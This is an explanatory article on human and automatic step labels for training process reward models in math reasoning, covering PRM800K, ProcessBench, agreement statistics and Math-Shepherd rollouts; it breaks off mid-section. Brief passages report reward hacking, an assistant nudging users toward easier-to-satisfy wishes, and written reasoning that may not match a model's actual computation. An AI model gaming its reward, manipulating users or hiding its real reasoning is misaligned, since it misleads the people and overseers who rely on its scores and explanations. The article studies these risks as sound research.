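# Human and automatic step labels for training reward models on reasoning

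## Step-by-step reasoning, reward models and step labels

When a language model solves a mathematics problem, it usually writes out its working before it gives an answer. A *step label* marks one step of that working as right, wrong or a number in between. Researchers use these labels to train a second model, a *process reward model*, which can score the steps of unlabelled solutions. People produce some of the labels by reading the steps. Automatic procedures produce others from little more than the problem's known answer, which makes these labels easier to produce in bulk. The two methods can give the same step different labels, and a reward model trained on either kind of label also learns the errors in it.

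### Solutions as lists of steps

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. The model can therefore use intermediate results it has already written. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model of 6 billion parameters on grade-school math problems, and it solved 20.6% of them. When they trained it to give just the answer, it solved only 5.2%. However, mistakes also stay in the text, and in the models of 2021, one early mistake often ruined everything after it.

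Researchers define a step by convention. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI study, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) defined it as one line of text. They had the *generator*, the model that writes the solutions, put each step on its own line. They then kept the solutions that reached the right answer and trained the generator on those for a single pass, only to teach it the format. Other groups split solutions at blank lines.

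Research in this area often uses two problem sets. Cobbe and colleagues released *GSM8K*, which holds 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced *MATH*, which holds 12,500 high-school competition problems whose answers a program can check by exact match. Neither set is hard for the best models any more. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 solved almost all of MATH in December 2024. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 do not report a score on MATH-500, the 500-problem subset that most papers use.

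### What a reward model does

A reward model takes a problem and a solution and returns a score for how good the solution is. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides the uses of reward models into getting better answers from a trained generator and training the generator further.

A simple way to use a reward model is to rank solutions. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one by its final answer alone, and trained a reward model, which they called a verifier, to predict the label. For each new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one with the highest score. This improved accuracy about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. With their 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose as the number of candidates increased to about 400, then began to fall. Their explanation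 is that a large enough pool contains wrong solutions to which the verifier gives high scores.

In the second use, reinforcement learning, the generator writes a solution, the reward model scores it, and an update to the generator's weights makes high-scoring text more likely. A reward model that scores steps can reward each one separately. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, gave a reward at the end of each step instead of the usual single reward at the end of the solution. Reward hacking, in which the generator learns to produce text that scores better than it should, is a bigger danger here because every update pushes the generator towards whatever scores well. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model against a reward model built on human step labels, and the training collapsed in fewer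 than 50 iterations.

### Outcome and process reward models

An *outcome reward model* (ORM) is trained on one label per solution, which depends only on whether the final answer is right, and it gives the whole solution one score. A *process reward model* (PRM) is trained on a label for each step and gives a score after each step. This difference matches the distinction in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) between a wrong final answer and an error anywhere in the reasoning, whether or not the final answer is right.

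Training a PRM is ordinary classification. Suppose a solution has $K$ steps. Step $i$ carries a label $y_i$, which is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, and the PRM gives it a score $r_i$ between 0 and 1. The usual loss is the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[\,y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\Big].$$

When a step's label is 0 or 1, only one of the two terms is nonzero. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.11$ if the label is 1 and $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.30$ if the label is 0, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total loss. An ORM uses the same loss with a single term for the whole solution. Labels can also be fractions, in which case the loss is lowest when the score equals the fraction.

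This formula does not depend on where $y_i$ came from, so if a labelling method regularly marks some kind of bad step as good, the PRM gets a lower loss by doing the same.

Ranking whole solutions requires combining the step scores into a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if each score is the probability that its step is correct given that the earlier ones are. Wang and colleagues take the minimum. Multiplying penalizes long solutions. Four steps scored 0.95 each have a product of 0.81 and ten have a product of 0.60, while the minimum is 0.95 in both cases. The choice made little difference in Lightman and colleagues' results. When their PRM picked from 1,860 solutions per problem, it found a right answer to 78.2% of the test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, but the minimum did slightly better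 when they counted ambiguous steps as bad.

### Two questions a label can answer

The term "good step" has been vague so far, and much of the disagreement about step labels comes from that vagueness. The term can mean either of two things.

A step label can record whether the step is valid. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. Every step after the first error inherits it and also counts as wrong.

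Or one can ask: *can the right answer still be reached from here?* *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) puts this as a probability,

$$q_t = \Pr(\text{final answer is correct} \mid x, s_{\le t}),$$

where $x$ is the problem and $s_{\le t}$ is the solution up to and including step $t$. This is the *value* of the partial solution, a term from reinforcement learning. Value is always relative to some model that does the continuing. A strong model may rescue a line of work that a weak one would not, so the same step can have a high value for one and a low value for the other. Validity has no such dependence.

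A small example shows the two coming apart. A crate holds 2 boxes with 2 lamps in each box. A warehouse has 47 crates, and 39 of the lamps are broken. How many lamps work? The right answer is 149, and a model writes:

1. There are 2 boxes and 2 lamps per box, so a crate holds 2 + 2 = 4 lamps.
2. 47 crates hold 47 × 4 = 188 lamps.
3. 188 − 39 = 149, so 149 lamps work.

Step 1 is invalid because it adds where it should multiply. Its result is correct only because 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are equal; with 3 lamps in each box, it would have given 5 instead of 6. The right answer can still be reached from this step, as steps 2 and 3 show. If the step is corrected to 2 × 2 = 4, it becomes valid, and step 2 still starts from the same number. But if a weak model continues the solution and gets 47 × 4 wrong four times out of five, the value after this correct step is only about 0.2.

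Researchers use both readings and call both kinds of model PRMs, as Gadetsky and colleagues remark. Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) would reserve the term PRM for models that judge whether the current step is correct, and call the other kind value models. The difference affects how step scores should be combined to score a whole solution. Suppose that on a hard problem the value is 0.2 after the first step, 0.5 after the second and 1 at the end. The product is 0.1 and the minimum is 0.2, even though the solution is certain to have the right answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that value-like scores should be summarised by the last one, because it already takes all the earlier steps into account.

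Step labels have three main sources. A *human label* is a person's judgment of the step, as in PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 such labels that Lightman and colleagues published. A *rollout label* comes from having a model complete the solution from that step several times and counting how many of these completions, or *rollouts*, get the answer right. An *outcome label* depends only on whether the original solution's final answer is right.

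### Best-of-N

*Best-of-N* is the older of the two standard tests for a reward model. The generator writes N solutions to each test problem, the reward model scores them, and a program checks the final answer of the highest-scoring one. The result is the percentage of problems on which that answer is correct.

The baseline is majority voting, which picks the most common final answer among the N solutions without using a reward model. It is hard to beat. Zhang and colleagues drew eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an open mathematics model from Alibaba. On MATH, majority voting got 87.1%. At least one of the eight solutions was right on 92.0% of the problems, which is the upper limit for any method of choosing among them. A perfect reward model could therefore have added only 4.9 points, and differences between imperfect ones have to fall within a similarly small range.

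Best-of-N also looks at nothing except final answers. A reward model that picks the lamp solution above gets full credit for it.

### ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) directly tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a worked solution, or recognize that there is none. It contains 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first error, if any. Steps after the first error do not count, because their correctness is debatable. For example, if a solution gets x = 2 where it should have x = 3, the algebra that follows may be correct but still use the wrong number.

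The problems come from GSM8K (400 cases), MATH (1,000), and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (1,000 each). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, one of the twelve, then re-divided every solution into steps of comparable size, because the models had broken up their text in very different ways. Finally, the team chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers.

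The annotators had doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics and had to pass an exam first. They hesitated over the harder problems, so the team gave them reference solutions to consult. Three people read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three agreed. The team discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed, which happened with about 30% of solutions. Among the solutions that were kept, the first three readers were unanimous on 95.9% of the error-free GSM8K solutions and 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels on the olympiad problems may be wrong, and that the discarded cases may have been the most difficult.

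The annotators also found errors in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with correct answers and in 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH. As a result, most solutions in the hard subsets are flawed, and only 241 of the 1,000 in Omni-MATH have no errors.

A PRM gives scores, so the tester has to turn these into a verdict. One common rule, used in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), is to name the first step that scores below 0.5. The tester then works out two accuracies. One is the share of flawed solutions on which the model names exactly the right step, $a_{\text{flawed}}$. The other is the share of flawless solutions that it passes as flawless, $a_{\text{flawless}}$. The headline figure is their harmonic mean, called F1:

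$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{flawed}}\,a_{\text{flawless}}}{a_{\text{flawed}} + a_{\text{flawless}}}.$$

A 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels scored 48.0 on the flawed MATH solutions and 90.1 on the flawless ones, for an F1 of 62.6. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two scores, chosen because it stays closer to the lower one than the ordinary average, which would be 69.1. A model that never reports an error would score 0 on flawed solutions and 100 on flawless ones, for an F1 of 0 but an ordinary average of 50. Some models come close to this. When prompted to check GSM8K solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct passed every flawless one but found the error in only 15.5% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 26.8.

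ProcessBench was still in use in September 2026, but its early scores are old. The best result in the original paper was an average F1 of 87.9, from OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model prompted to look for errors. Newer models are tested on newer benchmarks such as Hard2Verify, where *Reasoning Jury* (2026) measured GPT-5.4 at 83.9 on a related score and the next best single model about ten points lower. Most controlled comparisons between kinds of step label used open models from 2024 and 2025, so their scores reflect the models of that period.

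## Labels from people: PRM800K, its rules and its reliability

The most direct way to label a step is to have a person read it. A group at DeepMind did this in 2022 and a group at OpenAI in 2023, and the OpenAI group published its labels as PRM800K. Researchers still use the set as a reference. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), for example, measures the accuracy of automatic labels by how often they match the human ones in PRM800K. The value of this comparison depends on the rules the labelers followed and how consistently they applied them.

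### The case for human labels

When a 16-step solution ends in a wrong answer, an outcome label records only that something went wrong, and the reward model has to learn from thousands of such examples where the mistakes are. A person can mark the first bad step, which also shows that the steps before it are sound. Lightman and colleagues see this precision as a clear advantage, especially on hard problems, where most of a generator's solutions contain a mistake and the reward model learns little from another negative outcome label. For a fully correct solution, the outcome label and the step labels carry the same information.

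People can also choose which kind of reasoning to reward. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the company's announcement of PRM800K, argues that step labels train a model to produce a chain of thought "endorsed by humans". An outcome label gives full credit to any route to the right answer. DeepMind's *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* gives an extreme example. A man changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The model correctly found that he uses six a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and got the right answer, 12. DeepMind had trained this model on final answers alone, so nothing in its training discouraged nonsense that leads to the right number.

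Uesato and colleagues also make an argument about incentives, which they had not tested. An assistant that talks to the same person many times and is rewarded for that person's overall satisfaction could do well by nudging the person towards wishes that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action separately, the reward for an action does not depend on how they rate later ones. Training then does not push the assistant to influence those later ratings, though it may still do so.

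In a talk about the project, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) pointed out that step labels do not need a final answer that a program can check. A person can check a proof line by line, even though it has no final number to compare with an answer key.

Human step labels are more precise than outcome labels because they attach to single steps. Rollout labels do too, so precision is a weaker reason to prefer human labels over them. The case for human labels over rollout labels rests instead on people's ability to reject a step that leads to the right answer for a bad reason. However, people judge only the written steps. Uesato and colleagues warn that written reasoning need not match the model's internal computation, so a model could write steps that people endorse and get its answer some other way.

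### How OpenAI collected PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues collected labels for the output of a single generator, which they had built from GPT-4. They recruited mathematics and physics PhD students as labellers because they needed people who could follow that output. Lightman said the job was similar to a teaching assistant's but paid slightly better.

The problems came from MATH, which has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems. Lightman and colleagues moved 4,500 of the test problems into their training set to make the PRM less likely to overfit, and tested only on the remaining 500, called MATH-500.

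The collection had two phases. In phase 1, a labeler saw several alternative next steps at each point in a solution and rated all of them. The solution then continued from a positive step, or from a neutral one if no step was positive. If every alternative was bad, the labeler could write a step. The work was slow, the alternatives often repeated each other, and some solutions continued for many reasonable steps without making progress. Phase 1 supplied only about 5% of the final labels.

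In phase 2, the generator wrote whole solutions in advance, and the labeler read each one from the top and stopped at the first negative step. The team worked in ten rounds, which they called generations. In each round, they sampled many solutions to every problem, scored them with their best PRM so far, and sent the labelers the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers, which they called "convincing wrong-answer solutions". The PRM had misjudged at least one step in each of these, and a human label could correct the mistake. The team then retrained the PRM with the new labels and started the next round.

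Lightman and colleagues stopped labeling each solution at its first error for two reasons. Without an answer key, deciding whether a solution is correct already means looking for its first mistake, so marking where it is takes little extra work. Stopping there also kept their comparison with outcome labels simple, because for a wrong solution the step labels then add only the position of the first error.

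The labelers produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Before training, the team removed the labels that they had collected for quality control and those from tasks that a labeler had not managed to complete. About 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained. The two phases produced very different mixtures:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that end in the right answer | 85.1% | 13.2% | 14.2% |
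| Steps that labelers marked as correct | 58.6% | 74.1% | 73.1% |

Phase 1 solutions usually reached the right answer because each one continued from a good step, while the rejected alternatives added many negative labels. In phase 2, most solutions were wrong by design, but each one added positive labels for the good steps before its first error. The other 13.2% had right answers, partly because the team added some correct solutions by hand and partly because the automatic grader sometimes marked a right answer as wrong.

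### Great, Okay and Bad

The phase 2 instructions gave labelers three main ratings, Great, Okay and Bad. The dataset stores them as 1, 0 and −1, and the paper calls them positive, neutral and negative. A fourth option, Unsure, was for steps the instructions did not cover, and labelers rarely used it.

A Great step is correct, fits what came before it, and is something a smart person might try. A labeler should be able to verify it within about 30 seconds, using a calculator or a quick search for a theorem if necessary. Labelers could rate a sensible attempt as Great even if it headed in the wrong direction, as long as this was not immediately obvious, because, according to the instructions, the model should learn to recover from failed attempts.

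Even a true step gets the lowest rating, Bad, if it is badly explained. A step counts as badly explained if a labeler would need pencil and paper to check it or if it depends on an obscure theorem. A step is also Bad if it makes even one false claim, wanders off topic, goes in circles or heads into an obvious dead end.

Okay is for steps that are correct but contribute nothing, such as a restatement of the problem, and for steps that stall. One example in the instructions is finding the last digit of $2^{10000}$. A solution might begin by listing the last digits of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The first few steps are Great because they help reveal a pattern. Somewhere between $2^6$ and $2^{10}$, the labeler should switch to Okay, because the repeating pattern should be clear by then.

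Another example shows where the rules place an error. The problem is to solve $x^2 + x = 0$, and the solution goes as follows:

1. The equation is equivalent to $x(x+1) = 0$.
2. If $x$ is not 0, we can divide by $x$ to get $x + 1 = 0$.
3. The answer is $x = -1$.

The solution misses the root $x = 0$. Step 3 is Bad because it presents an incomplete answer as complete. The omission starts in step 2, but that step is true as written, since it covers only the case where $x$ is not 0. Under the instructions, it would probably be labeled Great or perhaps Okay.

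A PRM800K label therefore mixes several judgments. A step can be labeled Bad because it is invalid, because it leads to a dead end, or because it takes the reader too long to check. The second reason is closer to the idea of value, and the third concerns neither validity nor value. The dataset does not record which reason applied, so *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025), which trains a PRM to distinguish kinds of error, had to use another language model to sort PRM800K's negative steps.

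The rule about sensible attempts reappears in *TrajAudit* (2026), a study of failures in coding agents, which are language models that write and run code to complete a task. Its annotators marked a step as an error only when the agent had settled on a flawed direction. Considering several hypotheses did not count as an error, even if some of them were false. Without a rule like this, annotators would penalize a model for writing out possibilities before choosing one.

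### A record from the dataset

The PRM800K repository on GitHub shows one phase 2 record in full. The problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. Since $200{,}000 = 2^6 \times 5^5$, and 20! contains eighteen factors of 2 and four of 5, the answer is $2^6 \times 5^4 = 40{,}000$. The generator's solution has 16 steps and ends with the wrong answer, 320,000.

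| Step | Content | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restates the problem | 0 |
| 2 | Proposes factoring both numbers into primes and comparing them | 0 |
| 3 | Writes 200,000 as $2^5 \times 10^4 = 2^9 \times 5^4$ | −1 |
| 4–16 | Factors 20!, compares the two factorizations and answers 320,000 | none |

Step 3 is false because $2^5 \times 10^4$ is 320,000. The labeler marked it as negative and rated four alternatives to it, but went no further with the solution. One alternative repeated the false factorization and got −1. The other three were true but unhelpful, such as a remark that one could use a factor tree, and each got 0. The record therefore contributes seven labels, five neutral and two negative.

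Steps 4 to 13 correctly work out the prime factors of 20! without using the faulty third step. These steps have no labels, so the PRM learns nothing from them.

The label on step 2 is debatable. The labeler rated the step only Okay, although it proposes the method that the reference solution uses, which sounds like something a smart person might try. The instructions describe the boundary between Great and Okay as fuzzy. For example, writing out the definition of $n!$ could be Great because it is the natural way to begin, or Okay because it states the obvious, and the labeler decides which.

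The record comes from one of the last generations, and the PRM had given the solution a score of about 0.01, so it hardly counts as a convincing wrong answer. Even the highest-scoring wrong solutions to a problem can include one that the PRM already rates as bad, and labeling that solution corrects the PRM less than intended.

### What a neutral label means

Lightman and colleagues define the neutral label in two ways. In the main text, it marks an ambiguous step, which might be subtly misleading or might be technically valid but a poor suggestion. In the appendix, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and a positive step is all of these and also makes progress. The instructions and the sample record match the appendix's definition. Step 1 of the record clearly restates the problem, and it gets a 0 because it does not move the solution forward.

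Researchers who use PRM800K have to decide how to treat its neutral labels. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* treats neutral steps as correct but suboptimal. *No Need for Explanations* (2025) tests whether language models can learn from wrong answers in their prompts. It does not ask models to label neutral steps, but counts them as correct when it labels whole answers.

Whether neutral steps count as good or bad barely affects how well a PRM ranks solutions. The best-of-N scores in the previous section, 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, come from counting neutral as good. When Lightman and colleagues counted neutral as bad, the scores were 77.4% and 77.8%. The highest and lowest of these four scores differ by 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500.

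How neutral labels are counted would matter more for a PRM that has to locate errors. If neutral counted as bad, the first error in the sample record would be the restatement of the problem in step 1.

### Marking the first major mistake

Uesato and colleagues had given their annotators a simpler task. The annotators read a model's solution to a GSM8K problem and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A step had a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or had to be undone to reach the correct solution. The researchers then labelled all the steps before the mistake as correct, and the mistaken step and all later steps as incorrect.

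This definition has no category for padding and no time limit for checking a step. Its second half resembles value more than validity, because it depends on whether the right solution can still be reached. The two groups also treat steps after an error differently. In the sample record above, PRM800K leaves the ten correct steps that factorize 20! unlabelled. Under the DeepMind convention, all ten would be labelled incorrect, because a step counts as correct only if everything *so far* is correct. A PRM trained on such labels should keep its scores low after an error, however good the later steps are.

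The DeepMind set has 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. PRM800K has about 80 times as many labels. Uesato and colleagues also focused on hard cases, labelling three solutions to each problem on which the generator's majority vote was wrong.

At first the researchers also asked the annotators to write a corrected version of the faulty step, but could not explain this task precisely enough. Some corrections gave the result of a calculation before the calculation, which is difficult for a model that writes one token at a time. The researchers also had no easy way to measure whether two annotators agreed on a correction, although they could for a step number.

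### Choosing labelers and measuring agreement

Both groups tested people before using their labels. For phase 2 of PRM800K, every labeler first worked through 30 solutions that the researchers had already labeled, and had to agree with them at least 75% of the time to continue. The researchers then added more control solutions to each generation and removed labelers whose work had become too poor. They also used the results to identify common mistakes and prepare training material. Most labelers presumably exceeded the 75% minimum, but Lightman and colleagues do not give an agreement rate for the finished dataset.

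Uesato and colleagues tested candidates on four solutions in which three of the researchers had independently found the same first mistake. They required at least three correct answers and admitted 21 of 91 people. The problems were grade-school arithmetic, so the low admission rate suggests that fewer people can check someone else's working closely than can do the arithmetic themselves.

Four of those 21 annotators still proved unreliable. The researchers gave 20% of the training problems to two annotators each and dropped anyone who agreed with the others less than 75% of the time. The four they dropped had produced 21% of the labels, and the researchers looked at the disagreements and found that these four had usually been wrong.

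They then measured agreement among the annotators who were left. Raw agreement can mislead, because two raters who both call nearly everything correct will agree most of the time even if they pay no attention. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

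On the task of finding the first mistake in a training solution, the annotators agreed 92% of the time, with a kappa of .915. On test solutions with the right final answer, where the question was whether the whole solution was free of mistakes, they agreed 87% of the time, but kappa was only .34. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) provides a more recent comparison. Two experts separately labelled each step taken by language-model agents that use tools such as web search, and agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of .767. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement that each pair of figures implies:

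| Task | Agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the first mistake (Uesato and colleagues) | 92% | .915 | about 6% |
| Label each step of an agent's work (*AgentProcessBench*) | 89.1% | .767 | about 53% |
| Judge a whole solution with a right answer (Uesato and colleagues) | 87% | .34 | about 80% |

The raw agreement rates are within five points of each other, so much of the fall in kappa comes from the chance correction. A first mistake could be at any of several steps, so two people who guessed would seldom pick the same one. But most solutions that reach the right answer to a grade-school problem are fine, so two people could agree on about 80% of them just by approving almost everything. The kappa of .34 means that actual agreement closed only about a third of the gap between that chance level and full agreement.

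Steps are also harder to judge when the final answer is right. Uesato and colleagues observe that a solution with a wrong answer often has one fairly clear mistake, while a flaw in a solution with a right answer can be subtle. The invalid first step of the lamp solution in the previous section is an example, because the solution can continue from it without undoing anything. One careful reader could call this step a major mistake and another could accept it.

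The effect on their results is large. They used these judgments to estimate how often each of ten models reached a right answer through faulty reasoning. For the best model the estimate was 3.4%, with both raters finding a mistake in 0.0% of solutions and at least one in 6.8%. For the worst model it was 19.8%, with both raters finding a mistake in 7.9% of solutions and at least one in 31.7%. The ranges for these two models do not overlap, so the labels can be used to distinguish a very good model from a poor one, but not to rank the six best models, whose estimates run from 3.4% to 5.5%.

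The paper also prints five randomly chosen solutions that annotators marked as flawed despite their correct final answers. In one, the annotator objected to a blank line before the final answer, and Uesato and colleagues say they would have accepted the solution. In another, the marked line correctly works out 60 × $0.10 as $6. The annotator may have objected to a rounding error in the line's calculator text, which reads 6.00000000000001.

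PRM800K mostly involves the easier kind of judgment, because about 86% of its solutions have a wrong answer and so normally contain a definite mistake. These mistakes may be harder to spot than average, since the team chose solutions whose mistakes a reward model had failed to detect. At most 14% of the solutions can show bad reasoning that leads to a right answer. PRM800K therefore has few examples of people catching such cases, although their ability to do so is a main reason for preferring them to automatic methods.

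### What labelers know about the answer

Lightman and colleagues showed their labelers the correct final answer because it could help them notice their own misunderstandings. They did not show a reference solution, in case it biased labelers towards one way of solving the problem. Uesato and colleagues showed their labelers a reference solution, as did Zheng and colleagues for ProcessBench.

Some evidence supports the worry about reference solutions. When Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to correct faulty steps, some corrections followed the reference solution too closely, even though the model had taken a different, valid approach. Annotators who do this when writing steps may also be too quick to reject unfamiliar steps. Zheng and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling annotators to check the model's solution step by step.

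Showing labelers only the final answer can lead them to mark the wrong step as the error. Under the PRM800K instructions, a labeler who reaches the end of a solution without finding a mistake must still rate a wrong final answer as Bad. This guarantees that every completed wrong-answer solution has at least one negative label. But if the labeler overlooks the real mistake, the negative label ends up on a later step, possibly the last. The solution as a whole then looks correctly labelled, but the label gives the wrong position for the error, which is the information human labeling was supposed to add. Zheng and colleagues instead discarded any solution that had a wrong answer but in which the annotators had found no error.

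Neither Lightman and colleagues nor Uesato and colleagues had people label the same solutions with and without the answer, so how much seeing the answer affects human labelers is unknown. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a related change on a model in *VersaPRM*. They adapted the PRM800K ratings into a prompt and had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, look for the first Bad step in solutions to multiple-choice questions. When the model passed a solution as correct, the researchers agreed 83% of the time after reading it themselves. When they removed both the definitions of the ratings and the correct answer from the prompt, agreement on those solutions fell to 7%. Because they removed both at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from removing the answer. A PhD student is also much less likely than this model to need the answer.

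Human labels are most attractive where no program can check the result, as with the proofs Lightman discusses. PRM800K does not test that situation, because its labelers knew the answers and the team used the answers to select the solutions. *Hard2Verify* (2025) comes closer. It provides human step labels for solutions to open-ended problems in advanced mathematics. Most of its annotators had an advanced graduate education in mathematics, but they still worked from official solutions, and each label went through three rounds of review. The whole process took more than 500 hours.

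Some newer projects also show annotators labels from other models. For *AgentProcessBench*, the experts could see step labels from three language models. Their final labels matched each model's only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time, which the paper takes as a sign of independent judgment. The experts clearly did not just copy, but two people who see the same suggestions may agree partly because of them, so the 89.1% agreement rate is probably somewhat inflated. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, has two language models label the steps first, and the amount of work given to people depends on how far the models agree. Where the models agreed fully, two people reviewed a random sample of 200 solutions and agreed with each other on the position of errors more than 95% of the time. These were the easiest cases for the models to settle, so the figure does not carry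 over to the rest.

### Errors in PRM800K and in later sets

Zeng and colleagues put the accuracy of PRM800K at around 80%, citing a discussion thread in the dataset's GitHub repository, which is much weaker evidence than a systematic audit. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / openai/prm800k issues and pull requests* lists two threads in which other users raise doubts, one about incorrect training data and another about the correctness of the step ratings.

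It also matters whether the 80% refers to whole solutions or single labels. Zeng and colleagues compare it with an estimate that 75% of their own solutions have correct labels. PRM800K has about 11 labels per solution. If 80% of solutions have no mislabelled step and mistakes are independent, then about 98% of labels are right ($0.98^{11} \approx 0.80$), and the dataset is a good yardstick. If the 80% refers to single labels, one label in five is wrong, which makes the dataset a poor yardstick.

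Errors in the human labels limit how well any automatic method can appear to do. If 5% of the human labels are wrong, a method that always gives the correct label will match only 95% of them. The PRM800K rules also cause mismatches when neither the labeler nor the method has made a mistake. PRM800K labels a true step negative if it takes pencil and paper to check, so a method that correctly recognizes the step as true will disagree with the human label.

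Newer test sets deal with disagreement by using several annotators per solution and discarding the solutions that stay in dispute, as Zheng and colleagues did for ProcessBench. *LSR-Ben* (2026), which covers logic and science, used three annotators per solution and discarded about 15% of the solutions. Its annotators for the science problems had a degree in the relevant subject. Each PRM800K record carries the identifier of a single labeler, so having three people label every solution would have tripled the work.

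Discarding disputed cases makes ProcessBench's remaining labels more trustworthy, but it also makes the test easier, because PRMs are scored only on solutions where the annotators could agree.

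## Labels from rollouts: counting how often a step leads to the right answer

PRM800K's labelers had to decide whether each step was true, useful and quick to check, and careful readers can disagree about these decisions. A rollout label replaces them with a count of how many continuations from the step reach the known answer, so nobody reads the step itself.

### Judging a step by where it can lead

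*Math-Shepherd* defines a good step as one that can lead to the right answer, on the grounds that people reason in order to reach a well-founded answer. The idea comes from Monte Carlo tree search, in which a game program judges a position by playing on from it many times and counting its wins. The program needs no theory of what makes a position strong, and a program that counts right answers likewise needs no rules about padding, dead ends or obscure theorems.

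Anyone with a set of problems, their answers and a competent model can produce rollout labels without hiring mathematicians. They can also label solutions from whichever model the PRM will later judge, whereas PRM800K covers the output of a single generator. The team accept that some of the labels will be wrong, as some outcome labels are, and claim only that the labels are good enough to train a useful PRM.

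In *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues at Google and the University of California, San Diego independently developed nearly the same method. They called it model-induced process supervision (MiPS).

### Matching steps against successful solutions

An earlier attempt to label steps automatically compared solutions with each other. Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, sampled many solutions to each problem and compared the steps of each wrong solution with those of the solutions that reached the right answer. They labeled the first step without a match as wrong, along with every step after it. In arithmetic problems, two steps matched if they gave the same intermediate result. For other kinds of reasoning, a second language model decided whether two steps meant the same thing.

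In the lamp problem from the first section, successful solutions might pass through the numbers 4, 188 and 149. A solution that adds the broken lamps instead of subtracting them passes through 4, 188 and 227, so its third step correctly gets a negative label. But another solution might first work out that there are 47 × 2 = 94 boxes and make a mistake later. If none of the successful solutions counted the boxes, this correct step gets a negative label too. A rollout avoids this problem because the model can continue from 94 boxes and reach 149.

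The matched labels helped only a little. Li and colleagues added them to the final-answer labels used to train a verifier, then tested it on solutions from three OpenAI models. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 30.6% to 30.9% with the weakest model and from 68.9% to 70.2% with the next, but fell from 82.3% to 81.5% with the strongest. On a set of commonsense questions, accuracy rose by about one point or less with all three.

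### The Math-Shepherd procedure

The *Math-Shepherd* team built their training set as follows:

1. They trained models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on the GSM8K and MATH training problems and had each model write 15 solutions to every problem. After they removed duplicates, about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems remained.
2. They cut each solution into steps.
3. From the end of each step, a *completer* wrote N = 8 continuations, each running through to a final answer. The completer was LLemma-7B, an open mathematics model, which they had first trained on MetaMATH, an enlarged collection of worked problems.
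4. A program compared the eight final answers with the known answer.
5. The result of this comparison became the step's label.
6. They trained a PRM on the labelled steps.

A step's label depends on how the completer continues from that step, and the rest of the original solution doesn't affect it. The exception is the last step, where nothing is left to complete, so the label depends only on whether the solution's own answer is right.

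### Hard and soft labels

There are two ways to turn the eight answers into a label. Let $a_1, \dots, a_N$ be the final answers of the N rollouts from step $i$, and let $a^*$ be the known answer. The *hard label* is 1 if any rollout succeeds:

$$y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The *soft label* is the fraction that succeed:

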